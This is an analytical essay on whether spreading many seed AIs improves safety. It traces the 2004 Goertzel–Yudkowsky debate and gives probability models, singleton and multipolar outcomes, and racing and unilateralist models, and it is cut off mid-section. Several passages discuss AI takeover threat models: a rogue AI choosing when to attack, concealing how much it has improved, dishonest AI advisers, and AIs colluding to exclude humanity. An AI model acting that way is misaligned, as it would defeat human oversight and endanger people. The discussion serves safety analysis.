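# Spreading many seed AIs as a safety strategy: the case for and against

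## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Dispersal, as an AI safety strategy, means creating many AIs and spreading them across places or owners so that safety does not depend on any one of them. An early statement of the idea comes from a January 2004 exchange on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-reaching technologies. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then developing a system called Novamente, suggested that an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being benevolent might be much easier to engineer than one with a 99.99% chance, and that wide dispersal makes sense if so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), replied on 8 January in *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He doubted that the less reliable AI would be much easier to build, held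 that its maker could not know the odds, and added that copies of an inadequate AI would not have independent chances of success. This account of Goertzel's proposal relies on the two sentences Yudkowsky quoted, which give the condition under which dispersal makes sense but not how many AIs to create or how to send them anywhere.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel had been arguing about AI for years. The SL4 mailing list, short for "Shock Level Four", began on 6 February 2000, and the Singularity Institute was founded that July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. One participant remembers, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that the main topic was whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. Goertzel admired Yudkowsky's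 writing on the subject but had doubts. In a January 2001 email, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, he guessed that even AIs programmed to be warm towards humans might become indifferent to them, since most would find other AIs more interesting.

### The terms

A seed AI is an AI that can repeatedly improve its own design, so it may start with modest abilities and become very powerful. In *Re: seed AI*, a message from November 1999, Yudkowsky took credit for the term and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The repetition matters more than the rewriting because each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one.

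The nearest thing to an example at the time was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as code, some of which spliced and altered other rules. One alteration turned "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Many altered rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them and carried on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. Spreading seed AIs therefore means spreading starting points, which develop later, possibly out of the builder's reach. Twenty that start out alike may or may not end up alike.

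Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity; "benevolent" means the same here. The term describes how an AI behaves, whatever its inner workings. An AI can fail to be Friendly without being malicious. In one scenario, which Yudkowsky recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved at the time, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process.

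The same book's glossary distinguishes an AI designed to be Friendly from one that currently is Friendly. Goertzel's percentages concern whether an AI turns out to be Friendly, whatever its designers intended. They also have to apply after the AI has rewritten itself many times, because Yudkowsky meant "Friendly" to cover AIs far beyond the human level as well as their early versions. A month after the exchange, Goertzel (2004) wrote in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that he strongly suspected an attachment to humane values would not survive radical self-improvement.

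Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months and a soft one lasts years, though people on the list used the terms loosely. Yudkowsky's glossary gave "days or hours" for a hard takeoff, while Goertzel's essay described Yudkowsky as expecting hours or minutes. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory's program might match a competent engineer on Monday and by Friday have redesigned itself into something the staff can't understand.

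Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, expected a soft takeoff. In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that years or even decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and a very fast rise in intelligence, because difficult technical problems would remain and because machines, like people, need long experience to develop good judgement. In that time, he expected whistle-blowers to speak out, the public to become alarmed and governments to act. In the message Hibbard was answering, Goertzel had agreed that a soft takeoff leaves room for regulation and peer review, but he forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

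The effect of having many seed AIs depends on how fast takeoff is. If it lasts a weekend, the first AI may already be in command when the second starts, in which case only one of a hundred projects would prevail. If it lasts ten years, many AIs can develop alongside one another. In a later essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel reconstructed the argument for expecting the worst from a fast takeoff. According to this argument, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and the result will probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that fit human values too poorly to keep humans around. Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense given the premises, but he rejected the premises.

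After a takeoff, the world may have one dominant power or several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a Friendly superintelligence that nobody was able to thwart. In a multipolar outcome, several AIs or AI-equipped powers coexist and none controls the rest. For example, five states might each have a superhuman AI, with none able to disarm the other four.

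The number of AIs alone does not determine whether the world is multipolar or a singleton. Under Bostrom's broad definition, a singleton could form by convergence if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to share fundamentally the same values. A thousand copies of one AI that want the same things and act together would therefore count as a singleton. Dispersal produces a multipolar world only if the AIs want different things, or at least compete for the same things. Bostrom also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. If he is right, a multipolar world could be temporary, and it might matter mainly because it affects which power eventually prevails.

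### Three things that "dispersal" can mean

Goertzel's phrase was "broad-physical-dispersal", and the thread's subject line referred to dispersing AIs "throughout the universe", so the original proposal was about distance. A bad AI around one star would have trouble reaching a good AI around another, and could never reach one that was far enough away. Bostrom noted that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were out of causal contact, meaning too far apart for anything one did to affect another.

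Running many independent projects on Earth is different. The AIs share one planet and very likely the same networks, so distance doesn't separate them. They have different builders, and so perhaps different designs, goals and mistakes. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort plans for making every AI on Earth safe largely by the number of AIs involved. Some plans allow no AIs, some rely on the first superintelligent AI to prevent any others, and some rely on a balanced net of many AIs that together stop any rogue from taking over. The classification also lists the number of teams and the degree of openness among the factors that affect an arms race to build AI, so the number of projects may change how carefully each one works as well as how many AIs result.

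The remaining sense is publication, which means releasing an AI system for anyone to use. Its usual form now is open weights, in which a developer publishes a trained model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publication increases the number of owners much faster than the number of designs, because every downloaded copy is the same model until someone alters it. Goertzel later took up open development in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). He and Pitt thought that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness, and looked for ways to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not. This keeps the 2004 idea of benevolence as a matter of odds, but aims for much better odds than 1% or 20%.

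Arguments made for one kind of dispersal often fail for another. Only dispersal in space offers protection through distance. AIs can restrain each other only if they can reach each other, so mutual restraint is mostly limited to Earth. This is a drawback of the original proposal, because the distance that protects a good AI from a bad one also keeps the good one from stopping the bad one. Independent failure is most plausible for separate projects with different staff and methods, and least plausible for copies, whether they run on home computers or aboard probes. Deliberate misuse is mainly a concern with publication, since anyone who downloads a published model could misuse it. Reversibility also differs, because a government can close a laboratory, but nobody can reliably recall a published file or a probe that left years ago. All three kinds of dispersal raise the questions of whether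 anyone can build an AI with a modest but real chance of being benevolent, and how much a partly good outcome is worth.

### Two reasons to expect safety from numbers

One reason is that at least one AI may turn out well. Suppose that each of *n* AIs has a chance *p* of being benevolent and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one is benevolent is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 20% and twenty AIs, this comes to about 99%. Yudkowsky used the same figures to mock this reasoning, in a story about a man who hides a lottery ticket under a hat and expects that looking at it twenty times will give him twenty chances of winning. With *p* at 1%, reaching 99% takes 459 AIs. The formula gives only the chance that at least one AI is benevolent. That AI would make humanity safe only if it could survive in a universe that also contains the failures, and could help humanity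 from wherever it is.

The other reason is that a majority of the AIs may hold the rest in check. This idea predates Goertzel's proposal. In a September 2000 message, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Atkins (2000) quoted J. R. Molloy's plan to choose the friendliest AIs as parents of the next generation and let friendly AIs terminate unfriendly ones, and replied sarcastically. On SL4 in May 2004, Mark Waser suggested that several Friendly AIs might check one another. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: One or more AIs??* that AIs without human instincts of fairness would more likely make a deal among themselves that left humanity out.

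Human history gives some support to the hope that AIs would restrain one another. As Bostrom observed, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to competitors, be invaded or see its people emigrate, and its reformers can take flourishing neighbours as a model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to check it in these ways. But these checks worked among human states, and they may not work among AIs whose aims might leave no place for humans.

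The two reasons require nearly opposite conditions, though people often conflate them. The hope for one success can work even with poor odds if there are enough attempts, and it works best when the AIs cannot reach one another. Benevolent AIs can restrain the others only if they are in contact with them and are numerous or strong. At Goertzel's lower figure of 1%, a hundred AIs would include one benevolent AI on average, and it could hardly police ninety-nine others of comparable power. The ninety-nine might still restrain each other out of self-interest, as rival states do, but that balance protects those with the power to take part in it, and humans might not have that power. So at 1%, the case for many AIs is far stronger if they are distant and isolated than if they are projects on one planet.

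### What the dispute turns on

The disagreement arises because having many AIs makes it likely both that at least one will succeed and that at least one will cause a disaster. Whether more AIs bring more safety therefore depends on how much a single success can secure and how much a single failure can destroy.

The first question is whether engineers can build an AI with known, modest odds of being benevolent. If partial competence produces an AI with practically no chance of benevolence, building many of them achieves nothing. The second question is whether the AIs would fail independently. If a shared flaw could make them fail together (a common-cause failure), twenty attempts may be worth little more than one.

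If both answers favour Goertzel, the benevolent AIs must still survive. They can do so only if the AIs on Earth restrain one another well enough or distance protects those that are far apart. Even complete success would leave a future shared by good and bad AIs, and whether that is worth the risk depends on one's values. Someone who counts one flourishing region among many ruined ones as a triumph will accept odds that someone concerned above all for the people now on Earth would refuse. The current dispute over open release and the number of AI projects raises most of the same questions, but there the AIs have human owners and distance does not protect them.

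## The case for spreading many AIs

In the lines Yudkowsky quoted, Goertzel suggests that modest odds of Friendliness might be much easier to engineer than odds of 99.99%. The rest of his argument depends on this possibility. Ordinary engineering often works this way, since the last steps towards reliability tend to be the most expensive. A rocket that reaches orbit one time in five is far cheaper to develop than one fit for passengers, and a company that needs only one satellite in orbit might sensibly launch several on cheap rockets.

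### How many attempts it takes

If *n* AIs each have a chance *p* of being benevolent and fail independently, their chances of failure multiply, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n* and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With twenty AIs and a 20% chance for each, the chance that all fail is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99%. The number of AIs needed to reach a target chance *T* is ln(1 − *T*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

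| Chance that each AI is benevolent | AIs for a 50% chance of at least one success | For 95% | For 99% | For 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 21 | 42 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 | 917 |

The last column gives a break-even price. A single AI with a 99.99% chance of being benevolent gives a builder the same chance of at least one benevolent AI as 42 AIs at 20% each, or 917 at 1% each. Dispersal is therefore cheaper if each 20% AI costs less than 1/42 as much as the 99.99% AI, or if each 1% AI costs less than 1/917 as much. Those ratios are demanding, but less so for a builder who accepts a lower chance than 99.99%. They may also overstate the expense of dispersal, because most of the cost of software is in designing it, and extra copies are cheap. However, identical copies would share their flaws, so copying saves money only if the AIs still differ enough to fail independently.

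Returns also diminish more slowly when each AI is less likely to succeed, so building more remains worthwhile for longer. If each has a 20% chance, the first adds 20 percentage points to the overall chance of success and the twentieth adds about 0.3. If each has a 1% chance, the first adds one point and the hundredth still adds nearly 0.4.

This argument depends on three assumptions. The 20% has to be a real frequency, meaning that about one in five such AIs would turn out benevolent. The failures have to be independent. And one success has to be enough, whatever the other AIs do, which is why distance matters to the proposal.

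### Why the AIs have to be far apart

Building many AIs is no safer than building one if they all start in one place, the one that improves itself fastest destroys or subdues the rest, and speed is unrelated to benevolence. The chance that the winner is benevolent is then *p*, the same as for any single AI. If *p* is 20%, humanity has a 20% chance of a good outcome whether there is one AI, twenty or a thousand.

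In a less extreme case, a benevolent AI has some chance *s* of surviving its neighbours. An attempt succeeds only if the AI is benevolent and survives, so *ps* replaces *p* and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*, again assuming independence. If *s* is 10%, twenty AIs that each have a 20% chance of being benevolent give a 33% chance that at least one is benevolent and survives, compared with 99% under the original formula. Broad physical dispersal is meant to bring *s* close to 100% by putting each AI where a bad one cannot easily reach it.

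Turchin and Denkenberger, whose survey of AI safety plans includes AIs on remote planets, add that space may remove a motive for fighting. Rival AIs might have compatible goals even if no finite amount of matter could satisfy them, because each AI could expand in a different direction and never run out of stars. The argument is weaker for Earth, where all the AIs would start and where people live.

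### Why not wait for a guarantee

Goertzel came to doubt that anyone could ever build the 99.99% AI, even if people kept working on it instead of spreading many AIs. Goertzel and Pitt gave several reasons why it may not be possible to prove that an AI is Friendly. A proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have struggled for centuries to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, it would need a formal model of the physical world too, and physics does not yet have a complete theory. More generally, they thought it implausible that people could be highly certain how beings far more intelligent than themselves would behave.

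In his February 2004 essay, Goertzel attributed the difficulty to self-modification. Nobody knew what happens to an AI's goals when it repeatedly rewrites itself, and he expected serious study of the question to begin only when researchers had moderately intelligent, self-modifying AIs to experiment on. If he was right, no builder in 2004 could be nearly certain that an AI would stay safe, and the sensible comparison was between one AI with modest odds of staying safe and many such AIs.

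The odds still have to be modest rather than negligible. Goertzel argued for this too, using the idea of attractors, which are states that a changing system tends to settle into from many starting points. He accepted that an AI bent on seizing all the processing power in the universe might be an attractor, since it would be hard to stop once it had this aim. But he guessed that few starting points lead there, and that a builder would probably have to program in a lust for power to get such an AI.

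Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued over the same point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, asked about a vastly intelligent machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought it would be unlikely to change that goal. Goertzel suspected that such a machine could not exist. He said that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so a real intelligent system would run partly on other processes and would tend to drift away from a goal so out of keeping with the rest of the universe. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but complained that the Singularity Institute had none for its own view either. He summarised that view as the claim that an AI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. The complaint has some force,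 but without proof on either side, *p* is unknown and could as easily be one in a million as one in five.

Another drawback of waiting is that other people may not wait. Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban on AGI research was very unlikely to work. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and to politicians that human-level AI is near. After such a moment, some countries would continue the research whatever the others agreed, and violations would be harder to detect than nuclear tests. Before such a moment, lawmakers would have to distinguish AGI research from research on ordinary useful software, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on tests that could do this. Goertzel and Pitt warned that a failed ban might be worse than none, because it could let countries less concerned with ethics take the lead.

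They concluded that serious work should start early. Hardware and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas take longer to turn into working systems now than they will in ten years, and slower development gives ethical theory more time to keep up. If they were right, a team that waits for near-certainty is likely to see someone else's doubtful AI arrive first. This strongly supports accepting modest odds, but it gives less support to dispersal in space, since a team in a hurry can release an AI on Earth long before it can send one anywhere else.

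### Distrust of whoever builds the only one

Goertzel's remaining reasons are political. If one AI ends up in control of the world, its builders' values and mistakes affect everyone. Goertzel and Pitt were strongly sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for all, even if the members are "genuine saints". In the 2004 essay, Goertzel hoped that a broad group of people would choose the ethical principle behind the first powerful AIs, and he opposed leaving the choice to one person or a tiny research team. He also expected that an AI built to watch over humanity and block dangerous technology would most likely come from a power bloc pursuing its own interests. If several groups built AIs, no single group's ambition or error would determine the future. OpenAI's founders made a related argument in 2015, when they called for AI to be distributed as widely as safety allowed.

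Other writers have reached similar views from political theory. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann for the non-profit Foresight Institute, collects decentralised ways of reducing the dangers of new technologies. It opens with James Madison's remark that those who design a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. A single protective AI poses the same difficulty. An AI strong enough to stop every dangerous rival could also do much else, and there may be nothing left that could restrain it.

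Goertzel and Pitt argued that a small group could not count on care and secrecy to avoid these troubles, because secrecy gives no reliable protection against people with bad intentions. Someone could subvert the group's leaders, an outside party could take the project by force, or a member could defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. A closed project also loses outside criticism. They cited Linus's law, a maxim from open-source programming that bugs become easy to find when enough people look at the code.

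Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that openness has its own danger, because terrorists could turn an open-source AGI project into something terribly destructive. They were somewhat reassured that terrorist groups make little use of the public knowledge about many dangerous technologies, apparently because their members can seldom turn published research into working machines. They conceded that nobody could estimate how much protection this lack of skill gives. It probably gives less protection with AI than with most technologies, because a capable AI can supply the missing engineering skill.

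Goertzel did not always favour many AIs over one, either. The two main options in his 2004 essay were to let an AI devoted to joy, growth and free choice improve itself without limit, or to install an AI ruler that would keep humanity stable and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. He preferred the first and kept the second in reserve, in case experiments showed self-modifying AIs to be too dangerous. He thought a relatively small group acting with good intentions might be able to create the AI ruler. He mentioned only in passing a world of many different AIs, each developing some aspect of human nature in its own direction.

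### Several AIs as a check on each other

Mark Waser's argument on SL4 in May 2004, which Yudkowsky quoted at length in his reply, was more about error than power. In Waser's example, a Friendly AI thinks of an improvement to its own goals, tests it, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change in a very unexpected way that would make the improvement catastrophic for humanity. Three other Friendly AIs in close communication with the first have not made the change, so they see the situation correctly and outvote it. The first AI, still mostly Friendly and merely mistaken, reverses the change in time.

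Waser appealed to redundancy in engineering and to checks and balances in politics. A lone AI is a single point of failure, so if it fails, the whole system fails. He knew that Yudkowsky saw no real distinction between several AIs in close contact and one AI divided into compartments. Waser replied that compartments separate enough to catch each other's mistakes should count as separate AIs, and that if they are not separate enough, the designer should separate them further.

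Such a vote could greatly reduce the risk, but only if the AIs are usually right. Suppose that each of the four AIs has an independent 10% chance of accepting a harmful change, and that the change goes ahead only if at least three accept it. The chance of disaster falls from 10% with one AI to about 0.4% with four. Now suppose, using Goertzel's figure of 20%, that each AI has an 80% chance of being on the wrong side. The harmful change then goes ahead about 82% of the time, slightly more often than with one AI. Waser's argument therefore does not work for the kind of AI Goertzel had in mind. It also assumes that the AI in error will accept the result of the vote, which is plausible in Waser's example because that AI is still mostly Friendly.

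Goertzel and Pitt made a similar proposal in 2012 for what they called a society of AGIs. If its members have roughly similar ethics and one starts to go wrong, the others can correct it. They compared this with BitTorrent, the file-sharing network, and with Bitcoin, both of which work properly as long as most participating computers behave as designed. In a very large network, one rogue has little chance of gaining control of enough machines to disrupt it.

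Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged two limits. First, a society of AGIs cannot protect itself against a member that undergoes a hard takeoff and changes its ethics at the same time, because that member may become too powerful before the others react. They thought the difficulty of seizing resources from a largely uniform community might slow such a member down. Second, the arrangement works better if the AIs can read one another's minds, which favours designs that store knowledge in an explicit form. The easiest case would be Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements, since every copy would express its thoughts in the same terms. But most AGI researchers doubted that such an explicit design could ever become generally intelligent. OpenCog, Goertzel's own project, included plans for a mechanism to translate thoughts between AIs, but nobody had built it yet. AIs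 that are more alike understand each other better but are also more likely to share the same blind spot, a drawback that Goertzel and Pitt did not dwell on.

They credited the idea to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher at Self-Aware Systems. In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), Omohundro gave a reason why powerful AIs might keep the peace even without similar ethics. A superintelligence with no rivals would tend to become compact and energy-efficient. Once it had a rival, it would have a reason to make its own structure so complicated that the rival had to waste resources sensing and predicting it. This would take few resources, because hard problems are easier to pose than to solve. (Omohundro was assuming that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science which implies that some problems are far harder to solve than their answers are to check.) Both sides would use up resources in what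 he called "Mutually Assured Distraction", so both would do better to agree to coexist peacefully.

Goertzel and Pitt described this as an argument about agents of roughly equal power, but Omohundro's own claim was more ambitious. He thought the gap between posing problems and solving them might let some weaker entities coexist with stronger ones, which matters to anyone hoping humans could live alongside more powerful AIs. He did not say how much weaker an entity could be and still survive, and he left open in his slides whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins.

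Omohundro also thought that peace would have to be enforced. He assumed a future with a mixture of humans, AIs and hybrids, only some of them designed to be cooperative, and he wanted social contracts that the participants would enforce themselves. They would monitor one another, act in groups against offenders, limit the power of any individual, block certain kinds of collusion and punish members who failed to punish offenders. He modeled this on the immune system, which restrains cancer, and on police and courts, which restrain criminals. He thought that people would need AIs to design such a system, and that they would first have to be able to trust those AIs. Much of the debate is about whether anyone can build trustworthy AIs.

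### Many seed AIs as a last resort

Turchin and Denkenberger developed the comparison with an immune system into a class of safety plans that rely on a net of many AIs. The net's combined intelligence would exceed that of any single rogue AI, at least for some time, and its members would already have taken the easy gains, such as buying up hardware, that a rogue would need for rapid growth. The members would also have different final goals, so a serious mistake in defining one AI's goal would not determine the whole outcome. Turchin and Denkenberger accepted that, with such variety, some members may have goals that are harmful to humans. They left open whether a net would remain stable or would end in a war between AIs or the dictatorship of one.

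The number of AIs in a net would depend on the speed of takeoff and the number of teams. A world with two AIs might resemble the Cold War, and one with a few dozen might resemble the present system of states. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that inventors have sometimes reached the same goal at nearly the same time, as when two applicants filed for telephone patents within three hours of each other in February 1876. From a 2016 list of 957 AI companies, most of which were not trying to build general intelligence, they estimated that there were very roughly a hundred serious teams. They thought this was enough for several takeoffs to happen at once without anyone creating more teams for the purpose.

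Turchin and Denkenberger also considered starting many seed AIs simultaneously, which is very close to Goertzel's suggestion. The AIs would begin from slightly different conditions and form an ecosystem with different values. They expected the consequences to be unpredictable and recommended the measure only as a backup if people had lost control of the first seed AI. They also mentioned a version in which people restart a saved copy of the escaped AI, though the copy would presumably have whatever fault caused the loss of control.

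The idea is easier to defend as a last resort than as a first choice. Once a hostile AI is loose, a few more bad AIs may add little to the danger, and even a 1% chance that a new one will help is worth something. But the new AIs would start far behind one that was already improving itself and had strong reasons to stop them. They would probably be too late if takeoff lasts days, but they might catch up if it lasts years. In that time, though, people might also find a way to stop the first AI without releasing any more.

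## The case against: every release is another chance of disaster

Unless a hostile AI is already loose, any release could be the one that goes wrong. If a single bad AI can ruin everything, what counts is the chance that all of them are benevolent. For *n* AIs that each have an independent chance *p*, this is

*p*^*n*.

If ten AIs each have a 90% chance of being benevolent, the chance that all ten are benevolent is only about 35%. Twenty AIs at 20% each would almost certainly include at least one benevolent AI, but the chance that all twenty are benevolent is about 1 in 100 trillion. Even Goertzel's 99.99% AI is safe only in limited numbers, since with about 7,000 of them the chance that all are benevolent is roughly even.

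Independence between the AIs, which helps in Goertzel's argument, raises the risk here. AIs that share their flaws tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that all are benevolent rises from *p*^*n* towards *p*. Twenty identical copies, each with a 20% chance of being benevolent, might therefore be about as safe as one.

The formula overstates the risk if a bad AI might fail to do much damage. Let *h* be the chance that a bad AI causes a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is then (1 − (1 − *p*)*h*)^*n*. For twenty AIs, each with a 20% chance of success, this is 85% if *h* is 1%, but only 19% if *h* is 10%. The risk is higher when each AI is very unlikely to succeed, because the builder needs many more attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the builder must release 459 AIs for a 99% chance of at least one success. Even with *h* at 1%, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe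 is then only about 1%.

### If one AI wins

If the first AI to get far enough ahead takes control, and each released AI is equally likely to be first, the chance of a good outcome is the average of their chances of being benevolent. Suppose a team's best candidate has a 50% chance of being benevolent and its nine others have a 20% chance each. Releasing all ten instead of only the best would lower the chance of a good outcome from 50% to (50% + 9 × 20%) / 10, or 23%.

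A head start for the best candidate reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If that candidate wins 80% of the time, the chance of a good outcome is 44%, still worse than releasing it alone. Adding weaker candidates could help if benevolent AIs were much better at winning. In a large field where 20% of the AIs are benevolent, each benevolent one would have to be four times as likely to win as each of the others to raise the chance to about 50%. But benevolent AIs may well be less likely to win, because safeguards can reduce performance. If each were only half as likely to win as each of the others, the chance of a good outcome would be 11%.

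Releasing more AIs does help when the competing AIs are likely to be bad. If five careless rivals are about to release AIs with a 1% chance each of being benevolent, releasing one candidate with a 50% chance gives a 9% chance of a good outcome. Adding nine candidates with a 20% chance each raises this to 16%, because they sometimes win in place of something worse. But adding nine more copies of the 50% candidate instead would raise it to 34%. A team in this position should therefore release many copies of its best design, if it can, and none of its weaker ones.

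### Which calculation applies

The table gives the chance of a good outcome for the same releases under three assumptions. Failures are independent throughout, and the last column also assumes that every release is equally likely to win.

| AIs released | One success is enough | One failure is enough | One winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One at 50% and nine at 20% | 93% | under 0.0001% | 23% |
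| Ten at 90% | over 99.99% | 35% | 90% |
| Twenty at 20% | 99% | under 0.0001% | 20% |

With twenty AIs and *p* at 20%, success or failure is almost certain depending on which column applies, so the facts that determine the column matter more than the exact value of *p*. Takeoff speed is one of these facts, because a single AI would probably win outright in a hard takeoff but not in a soft one.

In a soft takeoff, much depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An AI that wanted to kill people with an engineered disease would need to succeed only once, while the defenders would have to protect people everywhere. If such attacks are easy to carry out and hard to stop, a bad AI could cause a catastrophe even if the benevolent AIs around it were stronger. But if defenders can find pathogens early and repair software faster than attackers can break it, a few good AIs might protect everyone.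 The balance can also differ between weapons, which favours the attacker, who can choose the one that is hardest to defend against.

The number of AIs might also affect when a hostile one attacks. An AI planning to seize power gains by waiting if its resources are growing, but every new rival reduces its chance of winning. Suppose its chance of overpowering humanity doubles each year while the number of equally strong rivals triples. Its overall chance of success then falls by a third each year, so it does best to attack at once, however poor the odds. This partly helps humanity, because an early attack is more likely to fail and would alert everyone to the danger, but it also means more attacks, and one might succeed.

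### When to release a single AI

A team with several candidate designs may be unable to wait. Suppose that each design, once released onto the internet, could improve itself until it controlled the world unless something stopped it, and that a careless foreign laboratory will release its own AIs in twelve months. The team can release its best candidate alone, or release several and try to influence which one prevails. Releasing one is better if four assumptions hold.

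1. Other AIs can stop a rogue only while its lead is small. With a larger lead it could outthink all of them together, or conceal how much it had improved.
2. Beyond some threshold, an AI improves itself faster than outsiders can notice and analyse the changes. The first one to break an agreement to go slowly then wins before the others can react.
3. Before the threshold, several AIs could be of some use. If most were friendly and enough of those were already smarter than people, humans could ask them to vote on which AI was fittest to take charge.
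4. This benefit is smaller than the added risk from releasing the weaker candidates, because the brief period of human influence would not do much to change which AI wins.

If all four assumptions hold, the team should wait as long as it safely can, spend the time improving its best candidate, and release only that one. Accepting the third assumption means granting part of the other side's case. The conclusion depends most on the fourth, which is also the hardest to check in advance. Nobody knows how long the useful period before the threshold would last, or whether AIs would give honest answers during it.

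One proposal would change the conditions behind this conclusion by building the several AIs as advisers. Each would estimate what the world would look like if a given candidate took charge, and people would use the estimates to choose a candidate or design a better one. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI whose values are 90% right may still create a future that people would hate. But an adviser with imperfect values could help if it were capable and honest, and the plan could work as long as most of the advisers were both.

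This standard is easier to meet, but it is still well above Goertzel's figures. If nine independent advisers each have a 60% chance of being honest, the chance of an honest majority is 73%. If each has a 20% chance, it falls to 2%. The plan also does not reduce the number of dangerous AIs, because an adviser clever enough to judge a future superintelligence may be clever enough to do harm. If one dishonest adviser on the internet could cause a catastrophe, all nine need to be honest, and at 60% each the chance of that is 1%. The proposal is much more attractive if people can keep the advisers confined while consulting them.

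### The most optimistic builder decides

The discussion so far has assumed that one team chooses how many AIs to release. With many independent teams, any one of them can make that choice for everyone, which causes trouble even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagined *N* people who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the step's true value *V*, so each relies on an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error.

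If the step is harmful, *V* is negative, and each person has some chance *q* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake and acts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, the same formula as for at least one success. With *V* at −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *q* is about 16%, so the chance that somebody takes the harmful step is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The group errs even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the person with the highest estimate decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high.

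Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have brought in wild rabbits but had not. Austin expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

A builder who thinks their AI has a 20% chance of being benevolent is in a similar position. Other teams with similar systems may have estimated 1% and held back. The AIs that get released will tend to be those whose builders were most optimistic, so their real odds will on average be worse than the builders think. This weakens the calculation for many projects on Earth, even if every builder's estimate is unbiased. But if release is beneficial, having many builders helps, because a few overcautious ones cannot prevent it.

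The paper offers several remedies. People can pool their information, follow existing laws, or vote and abide by the result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February agreed on safety guidelines. People who cannot communicate can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, good and bad steps are equally common, and the errors are as large as the differences in true value. The best rule for two people is then to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54. For four people, the threshold is 1.

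Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised a serious objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved, and it is not clear that history would have gone better if those dissidents had all conformed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on this concession to argue that unilateral action has mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues' answer to the objection is that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateralism was healthy. The objection is strong for leaks and unpopular ideas, where others can usually respond to a mistake. It is weaker for seed AIs, because a good record over many small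 risks is weak evidence about a step that might be fatal the first time it goes wrong.

### What competition does to safety

More teams can also make each team less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first AI built determines the outcome. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

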